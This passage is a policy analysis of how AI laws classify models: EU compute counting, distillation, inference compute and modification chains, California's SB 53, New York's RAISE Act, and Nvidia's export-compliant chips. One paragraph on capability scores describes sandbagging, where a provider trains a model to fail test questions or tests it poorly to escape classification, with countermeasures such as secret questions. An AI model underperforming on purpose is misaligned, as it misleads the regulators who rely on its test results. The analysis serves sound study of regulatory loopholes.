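The student's total is then 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its provider has to notify the Commission. If the same 10 trillion tokens were already public, the total would be 6 × 10²⁴ and the provider would not have to notify it, even though the student would be equally capable.

A developer can stay below the threshold with private data in several ways. The student's own training leaves 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for the parent to generate 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens. A parent with only 200 billion active parameters could generate all of them. Discarded samples also count toward the threshold, so a developer that kept one token in ten would need ten times as much compute for each token it kept.

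The developer might also publish the data first. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't specify who must have made the data public, or when. Read literally, they would let a company generate the 10 trillion tokens, post them online and leave them out of the count. The Commission could object that it excludes public data because developers may not recognize the synthetic text in it, whereas a company can recognize its own. Publishing the data would also give it to competitors. Still, the guidelines would be harder to evade if they excluded only data generated by someone else.

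Compute is also hard to count when the parent model belongs to another company. A developer that buys millions of answers from a competitor's model usually doesn't know how many active parameters that model has, so it can only guess how much compute the answers took.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. One is to regulate the student whenever its teacher was above the threshold. This would also cover "incognito" teachers, their term for large models that a company trains but never releases. The rule is simple, but it would capture small and fairly weak students of large teachers. In the EU, the providers of these students could probably try to rebut the presumption. The rule would also need to set a minimum amount of distillation, because the training data of almost any new model trained on web text includes some output from larger models. New York's law has a clause on distillation,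 which the next section covers.

The AI Act may already cover some hidden teachers. According to the European Commission, a company counts as placing a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes essential for providing a product to others. Producing the training data for a commercial model might qualify, though this is not one of the Commission's examples. The company would then have safety duties for the teacher, but the student would still be below the threshold.

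The other repair is to divide the threshold by ten for reused models, which would make it 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. The factor of ten is at the high end of the evidence. It fits some experiments with agents that learn by trial and error, where a student with a teacher's help matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. For language models, in one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute for the same performance, a factor of 2.5. Some of their other examples are students about ten times smaller than their teachers, which doesn't mean the students were as capable as their teachers.

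### More computation at the time of use

A model also uses compute each time it answers a question. Developers can increase this compute by letting the model reason at length, or by generating many answers and picking the best. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made the approach prominent. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, generating ten times as many answers helped about as much as five times more training compute.

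By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the gains mostly level off, except in mathematics and coding. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. That threshold does not count compute used to answer queries.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total. But inference compute isn't a fixed property of the model. A customer may run the same model with little compute for one task and much more for the next, often on its own computers. The Joint Research Centre's compute study leaves inference compute out of the threshold for this reason. A regulator could instead assess the model at the highest-compute setting its provider offers, but this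 would not work for models that anyone can download. In the EU, designation under Annex XIII is probably a better way to catch such models.

Unlike the other routes, this one makes every answer more expensive, because the model makes up for less training by using more computing power each time it responds. The expense is large for a company with millions of users, but it hardly matters to someone who wants only a few answers, for example to plan an attack.

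Some of the same computation takes place during training, where the EU does count it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, searched through possible continuations before each practice move and then learned from the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and the learning about 10¹¹, so a rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models that learn from their own attempts at a problem also use compute to generate those attempts. Under the Commission's rule on private synthetic data, all of the attempts should count, including the failures.

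### Dividing the training between companies

A company can't escape the AI Act simply by paying others to do part of the work. If it has another company develop a model and releases that model under its own name, it is still the provider. If a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself. Renting computers from several cloud companies makes the total training compute harder to verify but doesn't change it, so a developer that used this method to stay below the threshold would have to misreport the total.

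When a company modifies someone else's model without acting on the original provider's behalf, the European Commission regards it as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, and the original was in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

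If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. This can be much stricter than the normal rule. If an ordinary model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times as much as one that doesn't know and can't estimate it.

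The Commission made the rule relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute to learn on a larger model. It also expected that few modifications would use a third of the original model's compute at first. But in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), lawyers report that they have seen institutions materially change a model's capabilities with far less than that. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider, but the modifier might not expect it.

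The rule also leaves a gap just below 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the company has used less than a third of the original compute, so it is normally not a provider, and the original provider doesn't have to count training that others do on their own behalf. Apparently nobody has to notify the Commission, although a single company that had done all the training would have to.

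Several modifications in a row create a larger gap. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and four unrelated companies modify it one after another, each starting from the previous version and adding 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they add 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the original training run used, but each company adds less than a third of the original compute, which is 10²⁵ FLOP.

The guidelines have no rule for adding up these steps, and they don't make clear whether a later company should compare its added compute with the compute used for the first model or for the version it received. If the comparison is with the version it received, the permitted amount grows at each step. The total after n steps can then approach (4/3)ⁿ times the original, so five steps are enough to quadruple it.

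The Commission regulates large modifications partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. A chain of smaller modifications can produce the same unforeseeable change with no new provider to assess it. Companies that planned such a chain together might count as acting on one another's behalf, but with openly available models a chain can form without any plan. The obvious fix would be to add up the compute used in all modifications since a provider last assessed the model. Each modifier would have to publish how much it used so that the next could calculate the total. Pistillo and Villalobos include aggregate fine-tuning in their 15% rule, though they don't discuss chains of separate companies.

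### Ordinary efficiency and deliberate avoidance

Most developers who use these techniques have good reasons unrelated to regulation. Distilled models are cheaper to run, expansion saves money, and longer reasoning gives better answers. A developer that would have made the same choice without the threshold is not avoiding it, even if its model ends up at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The choice is threshold-aware engineering only if the limit influenced the design.

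Pistillo and Villalobos discuss how developers could deliberately train below a limit, as does the Joint Research Centre's compute study, but neither source identifies one that has done so. That is weak evidence that nobody has, since such a developer would have little reason to announce it and would not have to send the Commission its compute estimate. By contrast, Nvidia openly designed chips to fit American export limits, as a later section describes.

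Bunching just below the threshold would be hard to detect, because Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and many compute figures are outsiders' estimates. Better evidence would be an internal document, or a training run that stopped just short of the threshold even though the company had reserved chips to continue.

The Joint Research Centre's compute study suggests that regulators should investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could reveal false reports, but it would also flag honest developers who use very efficient methods. Regulators would need the training records to tell the two apart, though they may want to examine both kinds of model anyway to manage risk.

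### The debate over compute as a proxy

The main arguments about compute thresholds date from 2024. Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against it in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She noted that some small models outperformed much larger ones, and that a count of operations ignores the effects of data quality and better training techniques. She also saw no clear scientific justification for a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations and expected any fixed number to become obsolete quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) likewise disputed that more compute necessarily means more risk. Cohere had a commercial interest in the question because such rules might apply to it.

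The Joint Research Centre's compute study, which Heim co-wrote, accepted some of this. It found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and proposed that regulators use the threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not to track a fixed level of capability. For this purpose, it recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The Commission could still designate a dangerous smaller model.

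The study also supports Hooker's view of fixed thresholds. It says better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and cites the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples. About 20% of R1's compute went into training after the main run, and this improved the model's reasoning far more than its share of the compute would suggest. If the compute needed for the same result halved each year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and would no longer be above the threshold. The real rate at the largest scale is uncertain because experiments to measure it would be prohibitively expensive.

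The Joint Research Centre's study nevertheless argued for a higher threshold. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and the study predicted that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

Better methods do less to weaken Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter. If every developer's methods improve at a similar rate, the largest training runs still produce the most capable models, and a threshold that moves with those runs still covers them. But if one company keeps a large improvement secret, its smaller models may be more capable than a competitor's larger ones, and compute would no longer rank them correctly.

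Distillation can also make a model more capable than one trained with more compute. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It is unclear how much this would have helped DeepSeek.

If a company gets much of its model's ability from a competitor's model, the model can be far more capable than the company's own training compute would indicate. OpenAI's accusation is about catching up with competitors, though, and is not evidence that anyone tried to stay below a legal threshold. The accusation also shows a practical limit of the EU's counting rule, because a company that has broken a competitor's terms of service is unlikely to report accurately how much data it took.

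A moving threshold would handle general progress better than a fixed one, but companies could try to influence it. One option in the Joint Research Centre's study was to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. A leading company could then announce an enormous run to raise the threshold above its older models, or keep one secret to hold the threshold down for its competitors. A higher threshold would also leave more models to the Commission's discretionary power.

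### Capability scores and user reach

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models under the AI Act. Besides the one on compute, they include proposals to measure capability or the number of users directly. The studies present the experts' views, not the Commission's policy.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren propose a capability score based on several public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The score is a weighted sum:

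$$\text{Score} = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Here xᵢ is the model's result on test i, wᵢ is the weight of that test and b is a constant. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results along which models differ most. Regulators would pick a reference model, and any model that scored at least as well would count as having high-impact capabilities. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for illustration and recommends updating the tests and the reference model every six months. If the reference model were still GPT-4o, the standard would by now cover models far behind the best.

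This would catch an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold misses. But a provider can make its model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It can train the model to fail certain questions, or test it with poor instructions and without useful tools. The proposal makes this easier because, to save effort, it would excuse a model that does poorly on an individual test from taking the rest, so a provider might need to fake only one bad result. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep some test questions secret to catch sandbagging. Regulators could also compare the results they receive with the high scores that companies like to advertise.

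A score can't replace compute entirely, because nobody can test a model before it exists. It could work well as a second check on models below the compute threshold. A provider trying to hide a capable model would then have to keep both its compute and its score low.

How a regulator combines test scores also affects how easily a provider can manipulate the result. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) address the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all, which they would test in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They want the method to be difficult to circumvent, and they compare several kinds of average without choosing one. If a model scores 0.9 in three areas and its provider deliberately lowers the fourth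 score to 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.7, the geometric mean is about 0.52 and the harmonic mean is 0.3. The geometric and harmonic means are better at excluding models with a serious weakness, but this also makes it easier for a provider to avoid the general-purpose classification by creating such a weakness.

User reach is meant to capture a different kind of risk. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Their main concern is bias. If a chatbot slightly slants its answers on a political question, the effect on one person is small, but across many millions of users it could influence public opinion, even if the model isn't especially capable. Providers above certain sizes would report monthly user numbers to the regulator.

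A provider could contest this by arguing that the Act's definition ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre model lacks. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for having an equivalent "impact", and the Act's preamble treats significant reach as a separate reason for classification.

A company could also evade a threshold based on its number of users. It could split its users among several models, each with a modest audience, while the chatbot looks the same to all of them. It could sell access through other businesses and claim not to know how many people use their products, and if it releases the model for download, it may have no count at all. A user threshold would also miss a dangerous model that only a few people use, so it could supplement a compute threshold but not replace it.

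## California and New York: compute and revenue thresholds without rebuttal

California and New York both regulate frontier AI developers based on training compute and revenue. A developer above the compute threshold has some duties, and one that is also above the revenue threshold has the full set. Neither state designates developers, so each developer has to classify itself. A developer above the thresholds can't avoid these duties by showing that its model is weak or harmless, as it could try to do in the EU.

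### From a federal threshold to state laws

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in both laws goes back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report on the training and safety testing of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models powerful enough to threaten national security. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold was set because a fairly small model might be dangerous in one field. The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

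In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same figure and added a cost test. According to a California Assembly analysis, a "covered model" was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers of these models would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the definition by regulation.

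Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because of its scope. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where and how people used a model, so even the most basic uses of a large model would face strict standards.

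Newsom then convened an expert working group, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which built on the group's recommendations. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it does little to address his worry about small models. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in its duties. These are mostly disclosure requirements, so covering a large but harmless model imposes less of a burden. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

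### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the act, which has three main definitions:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
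- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone under common control with it.

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds 10²⁶ and the model counts as a frontier model. But a company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to somebody else's model doesn't seem to become a frontier developer, however large the original was, because it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations of its own. The act has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for those who modify existing models. It also doesn't specify whether to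 count the compute for synthetic data or failed runs.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

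A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. The framework must cover testing, security, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. The developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments in each transparency report and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

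Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes a transparency report has broken the law but faces no civil penalty. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

The Department of Technology must review all three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be in the class, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests.

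The department can only recommend changes, so the thresholds stay the same until the legislature passes a new law. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers removed this power to address opposition to the bill and also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts California's yearly review with the European Commission's power to amend its own threshold. The center wants Congress to commission a federal definition based on capabilities, partly because the states' definitions may diverge.

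### New York's first version and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

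The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) as first passed with the amended version, which copies California's definitions.

| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute cost | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Model distilled from a frontier model | In the class if its own compute cost exceeds $5 million | In the class only if it passes 10²⁶ operations itself |
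| Developer with the full duties | Has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute to train such models | Has trained a frontier model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, then $30 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The first version also prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version dropped this prohibition but is still stricter than California's law in some ways, such as requiring incident reports within 72 hours.

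Removing the cost test closes one way to avoid the law. The first version measured cost at average cloud prices when training began:

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{C}{3600 \cdot H \cdot U} \cdot p$$

C, H and U (training compute, peak chip speed and the share of that speed reached) are the same as in the European Commission's hardware-based formula, and p is the hourly price of renting a chip. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40% of it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. The run costs $139 million at $2 an hour, which puts the model in the class, but only $97 million at $1.40, which leaves it out. As computing got cheaper, the law would have applied only to larger and larger models.

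The cost test also counted only the "final training run", as the developer reasonably assessed it. A company could have moved work into earlier stages or made favourable assumptions about prices. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if a rule counts only end-to-end training and excludes discarded branches, developers can game it by leaving out much of the development process. The amended law no longer depends on prices, but it still leaves open how to count some of this compute.

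Removing the distillation clause opens another way to avoid the law. A large developer could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and distil it into a student with 2 × 10²⁵. Training the student would cost about $28 million at the prices above. Under the first version, the student was a frontier model, so the developer needed a safety protocol for it before release. Under the amended version it isn't one, unless the state also counts the compute used to generate the student's training data and the total then exceeds 10²⁶. The developer must still have a framework for the larger model, but the framework can leave out the student, which may be the model that most customers use.

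The original clause also had gaps. It applied only if the teacher model had exceeded the 10²⁶-operation and $100 million thresholds, so a student of a student might not have been covered. The student also had to be smaller than its teacher and have similar capabilities, which a company could dispute. The duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, so a newcomer that spent $10 million distilling a competitor's model would have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause would therefore have mainly constrained large developers distilling their own models, and for them it would have worked better than a compute count does.

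### Three invented firms

Consider how the two-condition design applies to three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

Alder, a hypothetical technology company with $40 billion in revenue, trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it to hundreds of millions of people. If it has never trained anything larger, it has no duties under either law, because revenue matters only once a developer has passed the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The same model would be at eight times the EU's threshold. Leaving Alder out makes sense if its model is well behind the best ones, but less so if the company stayed below 10²⁶ through distillation or a more efficient method.

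Birch is a start-up with $20 million in revenue and billions from investors. It trains one of the world's most capable models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under California's act, it is a frontier developer, so it must publish basic information and report incidents, but it needs no risk framework and faces no civil penalty. Under the first version of New York's act, it would have had to meet every duty, because its training run would have cost about $417 million at the prices above. If Birch has $2 billion in revenue in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028, possibly long after releasing the model.

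A revenue threshold spares start-ups from paperwork, but a frontier start-up that can afford this much compute can also afford a safety team. New York lawmakers have since proposed covering firms like Birch. Their "RAISE Act 2.0" would extend the law to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

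A company with $10 billion in revenue cannot avoid the revenue threshold simply by training its models through a subsidiary with no income. If the subsidiary uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it is a large frontier developer under both laws, because they add the parent company's revenue to its own.

Splitting the compute might work better. Suppose one Cedar subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 6 × 10²⁵. Together they pass the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither does alone, and the affiliate rule pools only revenue. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, which probably covers the two subsidiaries. SB 53 has no such definition, but courts must interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, so a judge might well treat the subsidiaries as one developer.

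Cedar could also fund an outside laboratory and take a minority stake. If Cedar doesn't control the laboratory, Cedar's revenue isn't added to the laboratory's, even if Cedar pays for the whole training run. Neither law defines control, so a dispute could depend on board seats, vetoes and contracts.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should stop using a model's properties to decide who has duties. They would instead regulate the companies at the frontier, which they estimate number five to ten in the United States. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration.

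They argue in part that training compute has become a worse proxy for capability and harder to define. They point to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also ask what would count as training if a model kept learning while people used it. If a regulated model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, it is unclear whether the new model should be regulated too. States could answer these questions differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever answer exempted them.

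Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. American law already regulates many financial firms according to their size. A company's spending also changes more slowly than its technology, so lawmakers would have to update a spending threshold less often.

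One objection is that companies could split their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to determine whether entities are under common control, for example with the tests used in banking law. They also expect bad-faith attempts to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. Their reply is fairly convincing for a company that creates five subsidiaries overnight, but less so for an arrangement like Cedar's minority stake, which could have ordinary commercial reasons.

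The proposal would also miss dangerous models from developers that spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this the more worrying objection. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules even if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but admit they don't have a very good answer for everyone else. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 therefore also applies to their proposal.

A spending threshold also leads to disputes over which spending counts. Under the sample rule, the money must go towards models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad abilities comparable to a person's. A company could argue that much of its budget went to narrower products, and outsiders would struggle to check its internal research accounts. Revenue is easier to verify, especially for companies that publish audited accounts, but it is a poor guide to what they are building. A spending rule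 would probably put Alder in the class even if its models were mediocre.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid, in which a large training run triggers duties that apply to the whole company. SB 53 is close to this. Its compute threshold determines which developers it covers, but the framework must address matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models. The hybrid still has the problem of defining training compute, because it covers only companies that have trained a large enough model.

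### Disputing a status that nobody has decided

A company that thinks it is outside the class can act on that view. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to write a "coverage memorandum" recording how they classified their models, what they assumed about compute, and which affiliates' revenue they counted. The memorandum doesn't bind the state, but it would help the company later show that it took the question seriously.

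In California, a company may have no official act to contest until the attorney general sues it. It can then argue that its model used less than 10²⁶ operations, that the model is too narrow to be a foundation model, or that it doesn't control a supposed affiliate. The attorney general would presumably have to prove that the company meets the definition. SB 53 protects misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that wrongly concluded it didn't need a framework. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

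The company could try to settle the question before any penalty by asking a court for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' legal rights. It would generally need a real dispute with the state, such as one over a letter demanding that it publish a framework. It might also have to reveal how it trained its models, so many companies would probably prefer to comply or keep quiet.

New York comes closer to deciding which developers its law covers. Large frontier developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. The office publishes a list of companies, but they put themselves on it by filing. If the office thinks a company should have filed and didn't, it can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed, after notice and a hearing. The company could dispute its status at that hearing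 and then probably ask a court to review the result. A year without filing would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, though the attorney general could seek more for other violations. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against companies that don't register would work.

The office also divides its running costs among the large frontier developers. Each additional company on the list reduces what the others pay, so listed companies have a small financial reason to point out a competitor missing from it.

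A company can also challenge the law itself instead of its own status under it, as the AI developer xAI has done with two other state laws. In April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech and regulated conduct outside the state. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. xAI also challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

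A developer could make similar free-speech arguments against the duty to publish a risk framework, though as of early December 2026 there appears to be no such case against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A successful challenge could free every developer from the duties, whereas winning a dispute about one company's compute would help only that company.

The federal government may also override both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. Congress could override the laws but does not appear to have done so yet. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.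 The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so companies would still have to work out whether they count as large.

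## Nvidia's export chips: hardware designed to fit a legal limit

The best-documented case of designing AI technology around a legal threshold involves chips. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell AI chips to China if their technical specifications exceed set limits. Nvidia, the leading seller of these chips, responded by designing versions for China that stayed below the limits.

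These controls restrict products and don't designate a model, a platform or Nvidia itself. But Nvidia's response is an unusually clear example of how a company responds to a numerical limit, because it made the chips openly and anyone can compare their specifications with the rule. This was avoidance, since the chips were below the limits.

### Two conditions at once

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set the first limits. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

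- It could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all its connections except those to memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

The bureau would normally refuse the licence.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip gets different scores at different precisions, the highest counts.

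Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its connections to other Nvidia chips run at 600 GB/s, so it was only just over both limits. Its successor, the H100, was far over the performance limit, with a score of nearly 16,000.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to get below just one. By November 2022, a month after the rule, it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in 2023. The table gives approximate figures from Nvidia's and server makers' published specifications.

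| Chip | Performance score | Transfer speed between chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

### Why the first rule was cheap to satisfy

Transfer speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Suppose the chips spend a share f of their time waiting for these exchanges, and the exchanges then become r times slower. The training time changes by a factor of:

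$$T = (1 - f) + f \cdot r$$

For the H800, r is 900/400, or 2.25. If H100s spend 10% of a training run waiting, the same run takes 12.5% longer on H800s. For the A800, r is 1.5 and the run takes 5% longer. The slowdown is larger if the chips communicate more, smaller if they can keep calculating while data is in transit, and almost zero for a task that fits on one chip. DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, arranged the work so that most of the communication happened during calculation.

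To get the H100 below the other limit, Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's computing speed by about 70%, making a training run limited by calculation take more than three times as long. The A100 would have needed only a 4% cut.

If getting below one limit costs a and getting below the other costs b, the cost of avoiding the rule depends on how it joins the conditions:

$$\text{both conditions needed: } \min(a, b) \qquad \text{either condition enough: at least } \max(a, b)$$

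A chipmaker can therefore escape a rule that requires both conditions by designing around whichever one is easier to avoid. The second condition is still useful because it reduces false positives. Some gaming chips calculate very fast but have slow connections, which makes them awkward for training large models. The transfer-speed condition left them out, and when the bureau dropped that condition, it had to write separate exceptions for them.

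### The October 2023 rule

A year later, the bureau had concluded that some chips outside the original rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the transfer-speed condition, as the National Law Review (2023) also reports. (In its reply to one commenter, the bureau wrote that it had kept the condition, but the new legal text doesn't contain it.)

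The new rule uses two measures. Total processing performance, or TPP, is essentially the old performance score with a clearer definition. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length} \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{area}}$$

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second. The formula doubles this number because each step counts as two operations.

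A data-centre chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. These chips need a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse for China. There are two ways for a less powerful chip to fall into the lower tier:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

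A company could sell lower-tier chips to China without a licence if it notified the bureau first and the bureau didn't object within 25 days.

The A800 and H800 both have a TPP above 4,800, so slower connections no longer helped them.

The bureau added density to stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. With a TPP limit alone, Nvidia could have replaced one H100 with four chips of about 4,000 each, and a buyer could have connected them to get the same computing power. But each chip would be as dense as the H100, at about 19, so the new rule puts them in the upper tier. A company can still sell chips with a TPP just under 1,600 at any density, though a buyer would need ten of them to match one H100, along with the equipment to connect them.

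A designer also can't lower the density by padding the chip with cheap silicon from an older manufacturing process, because only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.

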